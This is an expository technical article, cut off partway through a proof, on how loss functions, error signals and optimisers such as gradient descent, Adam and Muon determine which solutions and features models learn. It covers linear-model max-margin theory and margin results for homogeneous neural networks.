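# How loss functions and training objectives shape the features a model learns

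## What a loss function contributes to a training step

A loss function scores a machine learning model's output on an example, with lower scores for better outputs. Training adjusts the model, usually in many small steps, to lower its average score over a set of examples. Common losses include cross-entropy for classifiers and language models, squared error for predicting quantities, and older ones such as the hinge loss of support vector machines. Many different models can reach an equally low score on the same examples but give different outputs on other examples. A long-standing problem in deep learning theory is to explain which of these models training produces and how much the choice of loss affects the result.

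A model here is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A neural network has millions or billions of them and computes its output in layers. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, divides a classifier into a backbone, which turns the input into a list of numbers called hidden features, and a final part, which turns those into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. More generally, a feature is any property of the input that a model computes and uses for its output. Whiskers in a photograph are a feature if the network detects them and its score for "cat" rises as a result, and so is the lawn behind the cat if the network uses it in the same way.

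The loss is one part of the training objective, which is the whole quantity that training pushes down or up. The objective also includes any penalties, for instance on large parameters, and the source of the targets, which may be human labels or simply the next word of a text. Next-word prediction matters a great deal in practice because, as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), most of the intelligence in current AI systems comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. The predictor is measured by cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next. A probability of 0.5 for the right word gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

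### From the score to the parameters

Nearly all neural network training is some form of gradient descent. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the average loss $L$ with respect to each parameter, and each step moves the parameters $\theta$ a little way against it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t)$$

The small number $\eta$ is the learning rate. In practice, each step uses a few examples instead of the full set, which makes the step noisier but requires much less computation. This method is called stochastic gradient descent.

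Gradient descent needs a loss with a useful slope, so it can't directly minimise the number of classification mistakes. A tiny change to a parameter almost never changes that number, so its derivative is zero nearly everywhere. *A Note on Margin-based Loss Functions in Classification* (Lin, 2001) lists smoother losses that people minimise instead. All of them penalise wrong answers, but their slopes differ, so they can lead to different parameter updates.

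The chain rule of calculus shows exactly where the slope comes in. Write $z$ for the network's outputs on one example and $\ell$ for the loss on it. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}$$

The gradient in a training step is the product of two factors. The first describes how each output would change if each parameter changed. It depends on the architecture, the input and the current parameters, but not on the label or the loss. The second is the error signal, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output, with one entry per output. If an engineer swaps one loss for another halfway through training, only the error signal changes in the next step's gradient.

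The error signal for a photograph of a cat on a lawn is one number per class, which doesn't show which part of the photograph produced the output. If relying more on either whisker features or grass features would raise the cat score, the network's own derivatives determine how much the step increases its reliance on each.

A loss function also affects how learning from one example changes the model's predictions on others. Ren approximates the change in the model's log-probabilities on one input, after a small training step on another, as $-\eta$ times a product of three terms, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The first term is the error signal on the training example. The second measures how similar the two inputs are for that network by comparing its derivatives at each. Together, these two terms give one number per class, and the third subtracts the average of those numbers, weighted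 by the model's current probabilities, from each. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, a single step on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for an image of a 9, but hardly affected the network's answer for a 0.

The error signal at each step changes the parameters, which changes the model's derivatives at the next step. Over many steps, a loss can therefore have a large cumulative influence on the hidden features, but only through the error signal.

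### The error signals of common losses

For softmax followed by cross-entropy, the error signal is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the target vector, which has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second is correct, the signal is (0.7, -0.8, 0.1). The training step moves in the opposite direction, so it raises the second logit and lowers the other two, the first much more than the third.

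Half the squared error, applied to the raw outputs, gives a signal equal to the outputs minus the target. *Backpropagation as Dirac-bracket dynamics of dissipative training* (2026) compares this with the cross-entropy signal and notes that both are prediction minus target. For cross-entropy, the prediction is a set of probabilities between 0 and 1, so the signal has length at most $\sqrt{2}$, a bound that *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) derives. The squared-error signal has no such bound because it uses the raw outputs, which can be arbitrarily large.

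With two classes, a single output $f$ is enough. For labels of 0 and 1, the cross-entropy error signal is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(f) - y$, where the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-f})$ turns the output into a probability. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) gives both this signal and the one for squared error, $f - y$. The other losses are easier to state with labels of +1 and -1. The margin, $m = yf$, is positive when the answer is right and large when it is confidently right. The hinge loss is $\max(0, 1-m)$, and its error signal is $-y$ for margins below 1 and zero above. The exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which underlies the AdaBoost algorithm, has the error signal $-y e^{-m}$.

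The training signal depends on where in the network the loss is applied. Computing squared error on the sigmoid probability $p$ instead of the raw output adds a factor of $p(1-p)$ to the gradient, by the chain rule. This factor is close to zero whenever the model is confident, whether it is right or wrong. If the model assigns $p = 0.01$ to the correct class, the gradient at the raw output has size 0.99 with cross-entropy but only about 0.02 with this version of squared error. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, remove the softmax layer when they train classifiers with squared error, because the layer appeared to impede optimisation. The vanishing factor is a likely reason.

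Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, consider language-model losses that are differentiable, depend only on the probability $p$ of the correct token (a word or piece of a word), and never rise as $p$ rises. They prove that the error signal of any such loss at the logits is the cross-entropy signal times a single number, which they call a gate. For cross-entropy the gate is 1 at every $p$. For the loss $1-p$ the gate is $p$, so a token with probability 0.01 produces a hundredth of the signal it would produce under cross-entropy, while a token at 0.9 produces nine tenths. Whether it is a good idea to reduce the signal from low-probability tokens depends on why their probability was low. The model may lack knowledge that the data could supply, or the data may be wrong, and Wang and colleagues point out that cross-entropy treats the two cases alike.

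For a single example, every loss in this family therefore pushes the logits in the same direction. The choice of loss matters when several examples push the same parameters in different directions.

### What the weights do in a linear model

A linear two-class model makes the competition easy to see. Its output is $w \cdot x$, a weighted sum of the input's features, and the derivative of that output with respect to $w$ is just $x$. The descent step becomes

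$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \sum_n a(m_n)\, y_n x_n, \qquad a(m) = -\ell'(m)$$

Every example contributes its label times its input, multiplied by a number $a$ that depends only on its margin. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, start their analysis from this equation, with the labels folded into the inputs. The loss sets the numbers $a$ and nothing else. For four losses they are as follows (the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, is cross-entropy for two classes):

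| Margin | Logistic, $1/(1+e^{m})$ | Exponential, $e^{-m}$ | Hinge | Half squared distance from 1, $1-m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -3 (confidently wrong) | 0.95 | 20.1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (right) | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (confidently right) | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0 | -4 |

The logistic and exponential columns are nearly the same at the bottom but far apart at the top. Under the exponential loss, a badly misclassified example has twenty times the weight of an undecided one, compared with less than twice the weight under the logistic loss. If that example is mislabelled, the exponential loss makes the error much more harmful. The hinge loss ignores every example with a margin of 1 or more. In the stochastic version of the step that Rosenberg (2015) describes, such an example leaves the model's weights unchanged.

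Unlike the other losses here, squared error penalizes correct answers for being too confident. With labels of +1 and -1, the squared distance between output and label equals $(1-m)^2$, where $m$ is the label times the output. An output of 5 for a label of 1 therefore has an error of 4 before squaring. The training step pulls this output back towards 1 as strongly as it would push a confidently wrong output of -3 up towards 1.

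In a linear model, a loss affects features only through these weights, and they can reverse the direction in which a feature's coefficient moves. Suppose that a linear model has ten training examples, nine with a margin of 5 and one with a margin of -3, and that one feature's value equals the label on all ten. The contributions to that feature's coefficient add up to about +1.01 under the logistic loss, +1 under the hinge and +20 under the exponential. Under squared error the sum is nine times -4 plus 4, or -32. From the same data and starting weights, the first three losses increase the model's reliance on a feature that is always right, while squared error reduces it. Later steps may undo that reduction once the nine outputs have come down.

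### Models that tie

Models that reach zero training loss can still differ on new inputs. Consider a linear model with two features, trained on a single example in which both features equal 1 and the target is 1. Squared error is zero whenever the two weights add up to 1, so (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, -2) all fit the example perfectly. Given a new input with features 1 and -1, these four models output 1, -1, 0 and 5. The training loss cannot rank them because it is zero for all four. The error signal is also zero, so gradient descent stays at whichever zero-loss model it reaches first.

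The solution that training reaches depends on where the weights start and how they are updated. Every step here is a multiple of the input, so it changes both weights by the same amount. Starting from (0, 0), small steps lead to (0.5, 0.5). Starting from (1, -1), they lead to (1.5, -0.5), and the model then outputs 2 on the new input.

The logistic loss produces a slightly different tie. On separable data, meaning data that some model in the class labels without error, no finite weights bring the loss to zero, but scaling up any weights that separate the classes sends it towards zero. Vardi (2022) notes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that infinitely many directions separate the classes when inputs have more dimensions than there are examples. The loss differs between these directions at any finite weight size, but it approaches zero along all of them as the weights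 grow.

In a 2017 experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of an image dataset with random ones and found that standard networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly. Networks this flexible can presumably also fit the true training labels while giving nonsense on other images, so a near-zero training loss does not rule out useless models. Ordinary training still avoids them, since the same networks, when trained on the true labels, fitted the training set and also did well on new images. Test accuracy fell only slightly when Zhang and colleagues switched off the usual explicit measures against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights.

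*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) discusses this experiment at length and distinguishes two choices that the instruction to minimise training error leaves open: which models to consider, and how to break ties among the best of them. Whatever makes a training process favour some models over others that fit the data equally well is its inductive bias. An engineer can build in some of this bias deliberately. In the two-weight example, a very small penalty on the squared size of the weights would select a model close to (0.5, 0.5) from any starting point. The part that comes from the optimisation process itself is called implicit bias, or, by many researchers, implicit regularisation. According to *Understanding and inverse design of implicit bias in stochastic learning* (2026), its sources include the starting point, the learning rate, the sampling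 of examples, the noise in the steps and the way the parameters encode the function.

The loss also helps determine which of several tied models training reaches. Its final value is the same for all of them, but its error signals during training influence the outcome. At a margin of 5 (the bottom row of the table), the logistic weight is small but positive, so training continues to enlarge the margins indefinitely, and the examples with the smallest margins dominate each step. With squared error, training stops once every output equals its target. For linear models, the two losses provably lead to different solutions, the max-margin solution for logistic loss and the minimum-norm solution for squared error (when training starts from zero weights).

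The model that implicit bias favours is not necessarily a good one. Researchers often describe implicit bias as a preference for simple models, which suggests that simplicity explains the models' success. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems connect good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models. They know of no comparable theorem for a property of a single model, such as small weights. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the benefit of implicit bias depends on the data and the architecture. For example, the model (0.5, 0.5) is a sensible compromise if both features matter equally, but a poor one if only the first matters.

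### Unlimited data and finite training

An older theory of loss functions instead considers which function each loss would select with unlimited data. Let $p$ be the true probability that a given input has the label +1. The ideal classifier answers +1 when $p$ exceeds one half. Lin lists the function that minimises each loss on average over the whole population. For squared error it is $2p-1$, for the logistic loss the log odds $\log(p/(1-p))$, for the exponential loss half the log odds, and for the hinge loss +1 or -1, whichever is likelier. At $p = 0.9$ these are 0.8, 2.2, 1.1 and 1. The values differ, and $p$ can be recovered from all of them except the hinge result, but all four are positive, so all four classifiers answer +1.

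Lin proves that many losses have this property, which statisticians call Fisher consistency. A loss has it if its slope at margin zero is non-zero and it penalises every wrong answer more than the equally confident right one. Some losses that penalise answers for being "too correct", including squared error, qualify under a weaker condition. Squared error pulls large margins back, but this does no harm here because a sufficiently flexible model can output $2p-1$ everywhere without overshooting.

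The result depends on strong assumptions, so it does not show that the choice of loss hardly matters, though it is sometimes read that way. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) stresses that the guarantee refers to the set of all measurable functions, in effect every function one could want. If the class of models is narrower, minimizing two different losses can produce different classifiers even with unlimited data, because each loss trades off errors differently. The theory also does not single out cross-entropy as the right default. Hui and Belkin find little theoretical support for the common view that it is a better stand-in for the error count than squared error.

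The larger gap is between the population and a training set. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) defines Fisher consistency as a condition on population minimisers, but training uses a finite set of examples, in which most inputs occur once, with one label. These examples don't reveal the probability $p$ at a given input. A large network can also fit them in countless ways, so different solutions again tie on the loss.

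More data removes many of these ties but not all, because the guarantee covers only inputs that occur in the population. If every cat in the population sits on a lawn and no other animal does, a classifier that detects cats and one that detects lawns make identical predictions on every example, however many there are. A loss that scores only predictions cannot distinguish the two classifiers, even though they would disagree on a photo of a cat on a sofa. Researchers call relying on the lawn to identify cats "shortcut learning".

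## Theorems for linear models: which solution each loss selects

For linear models, mathematicians have worked out which solution gradient descent reaches under each common loss. A linear model's features are fixed in advance, so the loss can only change how heavily the model weights each one.

A dataset of two examples is enough to show the main results. Multiplying each input by its label, +1 or -1, gives the vectors $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (2, 1)$. A model with weights $w = (w_1, w_2)$ then has the margins

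$$m_a = w_1, \qquad m_b = 2w_1 + w_2$$

Feature 1 is enough to classify both examples. Feature 2 is zero in $a$ and agrees with the label in $b$. Let $r = w_2/w_1$ be the model's reliance on feature 2 relative to feature 1. After very long training, gradient descent brings $r$ to -1 with squared error (and targets of 1), to 0 with logistic loss, and to about 0.15 with a loss that falls like $1/m$. All three models classify both training examples correctly. However, on a new input where feature 1 is 1 and feature 2 is 3, the output is proportional to $1 + 3r$, so the squared-error model predicts -1 and the other two predict +1.

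### Squared error: the smallest weights that fit exactly

In a linear model, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of every training input to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they therefore stay in the span of the training inputs, which is the set of all weighted sums of those inputs.

Suppose training converges to weights $w$ that match every target, and let $v$ be any other weights that do so. Then $v \cdot x_n = w \cdot x_n$ for every example, so the difference $v - w$ is perpendicular to every training input. It is also perpendicular to $w$, which is a sum of those inputs. Pythagoras' theorem gives

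$$\|v\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + \|v - w\|^2$$

Every other exact fit is longer than $w$, so gradient descent has found the minimum-norm solution.

The same argument shows that training from any other starting point ends at the exact fit closest to that point. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) note in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that this result still holds if each step uses only some of the examples. If training starts from zero, it also holds with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one. The result extends to any loss whose minimum lies at a single finite output, such as the Huber loss, which penalises large errors less than squared error does. The shape of such a loss away from the target affects the path training takes, but not the solution it reaches.

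Favoring small weights partly means favoring features with large values, since these need less weight to produce a given output. For a single training input (1, 10) with target 1, the minimum-norm weights are (1, 10)/101, so the second feature supplies 100/101 of the output. Measuring that feature in different units would change how much it contributes to the trained model's output.

In the two-example dataset, only one pair of weights gives both margins the value 1, so squared error has a single minimizer. Setting $w_1 = 1$ and $2w_1 + w_2 = 1$ yields $w = (1, -1)$, so $r = -1$. Feature 1 by itself would give $b$ an output of 2, which squared error penalizes, and the negative weight on feature 2 cancels the excess. The model therefore treats feature 2 as evidence against the label, although the feature never disagreed with the label in training.

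### Logistic loss: the largest margin

With logistic loss on separable data, the weights grow forever, so the useful question is which direction they grow in. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges in direction to the max-margin solution:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } m_n \ge 1 \text{ for every } n$$

Training with squared error from zero weights solves almost the same problem, but with $m_n = 1$ instead of $m_n \ge 1$. Both procedures favour small weights, but logistic loss allows margins above 1. Geometrically, $\hat w$ puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training example.

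The first step of the proof is to show that the weights cannot converge to a finite vector. Since the data are separable, some vector $w_*$ gives every example a positive margin. Moving the weights in the direction of $w_*$ lowers the loss on every example, so the gradient is never zero at finite weights. But gradient descent with a small enough step drives the gradient towards zero, which is only possible if every margin goes to infinity.

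Suppose the weights settle into a direction $u$, so that $w$ is approximately $g\,u$ for a growing number $g$. Under the exponential loss, which has the same tail as the logistic loss, each gradient step adds a multiple of $z_n$ to the weights for every example $n$, where $z_n$ is the example's label times its input. This multiple is roughly proportional to $e^{-g\,(u \cdot z_n)}$, so as $g$ grows, the examples with the smallest margin, called support vectors, outweigh all the others by an exponentially increasing factor. Nearly all later growth consists of positive multiples of the support vectors, and the early history of the weights becomes negligible, so $u$ must be a positive combination of support vectors. This is the optimality condition of the max-margin problem, and because that problem is convex, any solution that meets the condition is optimal. The full proof also has to show that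 a limiting direction exists, which this sketch assumes.

In the example, the max-margin problem requires $w_1 \ge 1$, so no solution can be shorter than 1. The weights (1, 0) have length 1 and give margins of 1 and 2, so they are optimal and $r = 0$. Only $a$ is a support vector.

Unlike in the squared-error case, this limit does not depend on the starting point. It depends on the loss only through its tail. The logistic and exponential losses treat badly misclassified examples very differently, but on separable data they lead to the same direction. The theorem requires separable data, and a dataset in which the same input occurs with both labels is not separable. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (Ji, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) shows that on non-separable data, training converges to a finite solution along the directions in which the examples conflict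 and diverges to infinity only along any remaining directions.

### Why the limit takes exponentially long

The full theorem says that after $t$ steps

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t)$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The logarithm arises because the pull on the weights weakens as they grow. At a smallest margin of $\log t$, the exponential loss has a slope of $e^{-\log t} = 1/t$, and steps of size $1/t$ add up to $\log t$. Dividing $w(t)$ by its length leaves an error in direction of order $1/\log t$. The training loss meanwhile falls like $1/t$. To halve the error in direction, one has to square the number of steps.

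It is possible to solve the two-example case exactly for the exponential loss with very small steps from zero. The weights change at the rates

$$\dot{w}_1 = e^{-m_a} + 2e^{-m_b}, \qquad \dot{w}_2 = e^{-m_b}$$

Dividing the rates gives $dw_2/dw_1 = 1/(e^{w_1 + w_2} + 2)$, and integrating this shows that $w_2$ levels off at $(\log 4)/3$, or about 0.46, while $w_1$ keeps growing like $\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. The model never unlearns feature 2, but its weight on feature 1 grows until feature 2 hardly matters. The ratio $r$ is about $0.46/\log t$, so it falls to 0.1 by about $t = 100$ and to 0.05 by about $t = 10{,}000$, but doesn't reach 0.01 until about $t = 10^{20}$, when the training loss is around $10^{-20}$.

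### How the tail of the loss changes the answer

The max-margin argument requires the nearest examples to eventually dominate the gradient. With the exponential loss, an example at margin 10 gets about 22,000 times as much weight in the gradient as one at margin 20. Scaling up the model's weights tenfold moves the margins to 100 and 200, and the factor grows to about $10^{43}$. With the loss $1/m$, whose slope is $-1/m^2$, the factor is four at both scales, so the farther example never becomes negligible.

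Ji and colleagues show that the direction such losses select can be worked out from the regularisation path, which does not depend on any optimiser. For each bound $B$, let $\bar{w}(B)$ be the weights with the lowest training loss among all those of length at most $B$. The regularisation path is the curve that $\bar{w}(B)$ traces as $B$ grows. Ji and colleagues prove that, for convex losses that fall steadily towards zero, gradient descent with small enough steps converges to the same direction as this path whenever either has a limiting direction. The main reason is that a gradient step never takes the weights farther from a point with lower loss. As long as the weights are shorter than $B$, their loss is no lower than that of $\bar{w}(B)$, so no step takes them farther from it.

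In this precise sense, a loss ranks models that all have zero error. When the size of the weights is limited, one of these models has the lowest loss. As the limit is loosened, the direction of that model's weights approaches the direction that gradient descent converges to.

To find the direction for the example, consider the best point on the path at some large length. The downhill direction there must point straight along $w$, since otherwise the weights could turn slightly without getting longer and reduce the loss. The weights are therefore proportional to the total pull of the examples, which for the loss $1/m$ means

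$$w_1 \propto \frac{1}{w_1^2} + \frac{2}{(2w_1 + w_2)^2}, \qquad w_2 \propto \frac{1}{(2w_1 + w_2)^2}$$

Dividing the right-hand expression by the left-hand one, and then multiplying top and bottom by $(2w_1 + w_2)^2$, gives

$$r = \frac{1}{(2+r)^2 + 2}$$

Substituting $r = 0$ into the right-hand side gives 0.167, substituting 0.167 gives 0.149, and further rounds settle at 0.151. The overall length of the weights has cancelled out, so $r$ stays at 0.151 however long training continues. For the exponential loss, the same calculation gives $r = 1/(e^{w_1 + w_2} + 2)$, which goes to zero as the weights grow. Steeper polynomial tails give ratios in between, about 0.05 for $1/m^3$ and about 0.0005 for $1/m^{10}$.

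At unit length, the $1/m$ solution has a smallest margin of 0.99 here, close to the maximum of 1. The gap can be much larger on other data. For the loss $m^{-p}$, Ji and colleagues construct datasets of $n$ examples on which the best possible margin stays constant while the margin that training reaches shrinks like $n^{-1/(p+1)}$. Duplicating one example in the two-example dataset suggests how this happens. With 100 copies of $b$ and one of $a$, the $1/m$ equation becomes $r = 100/((2+r)^2 + 200)$, and the ratio rises to 0.49. The copies don't affect the max-margin solution, which stays at $r = 0$.

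Some losses do not lead to a definite direction. Ji and colleagues also construct a convex, decreasing loss that alternates between stretches of $e^{-m}$ and $1/m$, and the direction of its solutions oscillates forever.

Exponential tails aren't better in general, because a max-margin solution depends entirely on the examples nearest the boundary, which may be unrepresentative or mislabelled. Ji and colleagues say that poor worst-case margins don't fully explain why practitioners avoid polynomial tails.

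### When the losses agree

In high dimensions, the differences between losses can disappear. In *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions*, Lai and Muthukumar (2023) compare the solutions selected by a broad family of convex losses, including logistic, exponential and polynomial losses, with the minimum-norm solution of squared error.

Logistic loss and squared error lead to the same direction when the minimum-norm solution is a combination of the label-times-input vectors with positive coefficients. Every example is then a support vector with a margin of exactly 1, and the two optimisation problems share a solution. The two-example dataset does not meet this condition, because its squared-error solution (1, -1) equals $3a - b$, which has a negative coefficient on $b$.

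Suppose now that each example also has a private feature of size $c$, which is zero in the other example. The vectors become $(1, 0, c, 0)$ and $(2, 1, 0, c)$. Solving for the minimum-norm solution gives coefficients proportional to $c^2 + 3$ and $c^2 - 1$, which are both positive once $c$ exceeds 1. The ratio $r$ of the weights on features 1 and 2 then changes as follows:

| Size of private features, $c$ | Squared error | Logistic | Tail $1/m$ |
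|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Large private features make the two inputs nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. Changing the weights to suit one example then hardly affects the other, so how the loss trades them off no longer matters. The solution approaches the plain sum of the label-times-input vectors, $a + b = (3, 1)$ on the shared features, which explains the limit of one third.

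Lai and Muthukumar's general condition is that the table of inner products between training inputs should be close to a multiple of the identity matrix. For random inputs whose features are independent, with variances $\lambda_j$ and no heavy tails, this holds with high probability for $n$ examples if

$$\frac{(\sum_j \lambda_j)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2} \gg n \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j}{\max_j \lambda_j} \gg n$$

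With equal variances, both conditions require only that there be many more features than examples. If a few features have most of the variance, adding low-variance features does much less to satisfy them. Polynomial losses agree only approximately under these conditions, and Lai and Muthukumar show that even this agreement can fail if the loss weights some examples more than others.

This regime covers only some practical problems. A final layer with 2,000 inputs trained on a million images is far outside it. Agreement between losses also does not guarantee a good model. In the last row of the table, the private features supply more than 90% of each training margin, so all three models have mostly memorised their two examples.

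### How the optimiser changes the norm

A gradient descent step lowers the loss more than any other small step of the same Euclidean length. Other ways of measuring length lead to other algorithms. If the length of a step is the largest change to any single weight (the max-norm), the best step is sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each derivative. If length is the sum of the absolute changes, the best step changes only the weight whose derivative is largest in absolute value, which is essentially what AdaBoost does.

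Gunasekar and colleagues prove that, with exponential loss and suitably small steps, each of these steepest-descent methods maximises the smallest margin relative to the method's own norm. No such general rule holds for squared error. In one of their examples, the solution depends on the step size and, even with infinitely small steps, is not the smallest solution in the method's own norm.

In the two-example dataset, increasing either weight always lowers the loss, so sign descent from zero raises $w_1$ and $w_2$ equally and $r$ stays at 1. Gradient descent on the same loss brings $r$ to 0, a bigger change than any of the tails produced. The theorem does not determine a unique solution here, because (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, -1) all have the largest possible margin under the max-norm. The solution that training reaches depends on the path the weights take.

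Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, is close to sign descent. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, plus a small constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that with logistic loss, two classes and $\epsilon = 0$, Adam converges to the largest max-norm margin. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, extend this to cross-entropy with many classes. They also find that the margin approaches its maximum at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ for sign descent and $t^{-1/3}$ for Adam, far faster than the $1/\log t$ of gradient descent. Both methods are faster because they rescale their steps, so progress does not stall when the gradient becomes small.

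The stability constant $\epsilon$ complicates this result. Once the gradients are much smaller than $\epsilon$, Adam divides by a nearly constant number, so its updates become ordinary gradient steps and, in theory, it eventually favours the Euclidean margin. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) calculates how long this takes. If the learning rate falls like $1/\sqrt{t}$, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps that grows as $(\log 1/\epsilon)^2$, which is about 340 for the common default of $10^{-8}$, before unknown constant factors. The model still has a nearly optimal max-norm margin at that point, and a substantial shift towards the Euclidean solution takes a number of steps that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$. The max-norm result is therefore probably more relevant in practice.

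Adam may not converge to the max-norm max-margin solution when it processes one example at a time. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which this version converges to the Euclidean max-margin solution instead. Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, remains biased toward the max-norm solution at every batch size.

Muon, a newer optimiser for language models, raises a similar problem. It treats a layer's weights as a matrix. Any gradient matrix is a sum of separate patterns, each with a strength called a singular value, and idealised Muon sets all the non-zero strengths to 1. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis show that, without momentum, this maximises the margin relative to the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. If the only training example is the matrix diag(2, 1), gradient descent makes the first diagonal weight twice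 the second, while the spectral solution makes them equal.

Real implementations approximate this operation with a few rounds of a polynomial formula and a stability constant. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that on separable data this practical version converges to the same solution as gradient descent. This happens because, as with Adam, a tiny gradient divided by a constant is still proportional to the gradient, and the polynomial is almost linear near zero. The theorem requires very small steps. With logistic loss, no momentum, inputs of length 1 and the standard settings, its bound on the learning rate is about $10^{-9}$, far below the rates people use. The theorem therefore shows that the idealised result need not describe real Muon, but it may not describe a typical run either.

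*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves weaker versions of these theorems for one class of neural networks, assuming a decaying learning rate and, for Adam, no stability constant. As *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) points out, a theorem about implicit bias does not by itself imply that one optimiser generalises better than another.

### Runs that stop early

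Most of these theorems describe the limit of infinite training, and real runs can look quite different. In the two-example dataset, a run from zero starts with both margins at zero, so every loss gives the two examples equal weight. The first step goes in the direction $a + b = (3, 1)$, so $r$ is one third under squared error, logistic loss and a smooth $1/m$ loss. The ratios of -1, 0 and 0.15 emerge only later. In a short enough run, the choice of loss would have almost no effect on which features the model uses.

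The link with the regularisation path also concerns the limit. Under the exponential loss, when $w_1$ reaches 10, the ratio is about 0.046 for gradient descent and about 0.00005 for the norm-constrained solution with the same $w_1$, although both ratios tend to zero. Ji and colleagues leave open what aggressive early stopping does under general losses.

The initial weights can also affect which solution training selects. Vardi describes results for diagonal linear networks, which compute a linear function but build each coefficient as a product of several weights. In the limit, these networks favour solutions that use few features. But if training stops at a fixed loss, even one as low as $10^{-10}$, and the initial weights were large relative to that target, they favour solutions with a small Euclidean norm instead.

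A model can still be accurate when convergence is slow. Vardi cites a proof by Shamir that gradient descent gives a large margin on most training examples after far fewer steps than convergence requires, which is enough to ensure good generalisation.

Longer training can improve a model's validation error rate even as its validation loss gets worse. Soudry and colleagues prove that if the max-margin solution misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually grows like $\log t$, because the model becomes ever more confident in its mistake. They also trained a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, a case their theorem doesn't cover. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the network's validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They conclude that one should use the error rate, not the loss, to decide when to stop training.

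*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result for long training. It studies high-dimensional data whose labels follow a logistic model, so some labels are random. With a suitable stopping time, the model's expected loss on new data approaches the best possible as the sample grows, but if training runs to the limit, that loss goes to infinity. Early stopping also achieves a nearly optimal error rate with polynomially many examples, while any model that fits every training label needs exponentially many. Noise probably accounts for much of the difference between the two findings, since a max-margin solution has to fit the random labels along with the informative ones.

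## Theorems for neural networks: margins, feature geometry and order of learning

Unlike a linear model, a neural network builds its features during training, so the proofs for linear models no longer apply. The max-margin theorem for logistic loss survives in a weaker form, for networks in which multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$:

$$f(c\theta; x) = c^D f(\theta; x)$$

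A neural network is homogeneous if its only non-linear operation is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and it has no constant terms after the first hidden layer. Vardi points out that networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, are not homogeneous. Nearly all large networks have skip connections, including the transformers behind language models.

### Margins in deep networks

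Scaling up the weights $\theta$ of a network that classifies every training example correctly raises all its margins, so the useful quantity is the normalised margin, the smallest margin divided by $\|\theta\|^D$. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) proves that a smoothed version of the normalised margin never falls once the training loss is low enough to guarantee perfect training accuracy.

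For the exponential loss, let $S = \sum_n e^{-m_n}$ be the total loss. The threshold is $S = 1$, and the smoothed margin is $\log(1/S)/\|\theta\|^D$. With $N$ examples, $\log(1/S)$ is within $\log N$ of the smallest margin, $\min_n m_n$, so the smoothed margin approaches $\min_n m_n/\|\theta\|^D$ as the weights grow.

The proof compares the growth of the numerator and the denominator under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Homogeneity determines how much of the gradient points along the weights themselves. That component has length $D\nu/\|\theta\|$, where $\nu = \sum_n m_n e^{-m_n}$. Every margin is at least $\log(1/S)$, so $\nu \ge S\log(1/S)$, and

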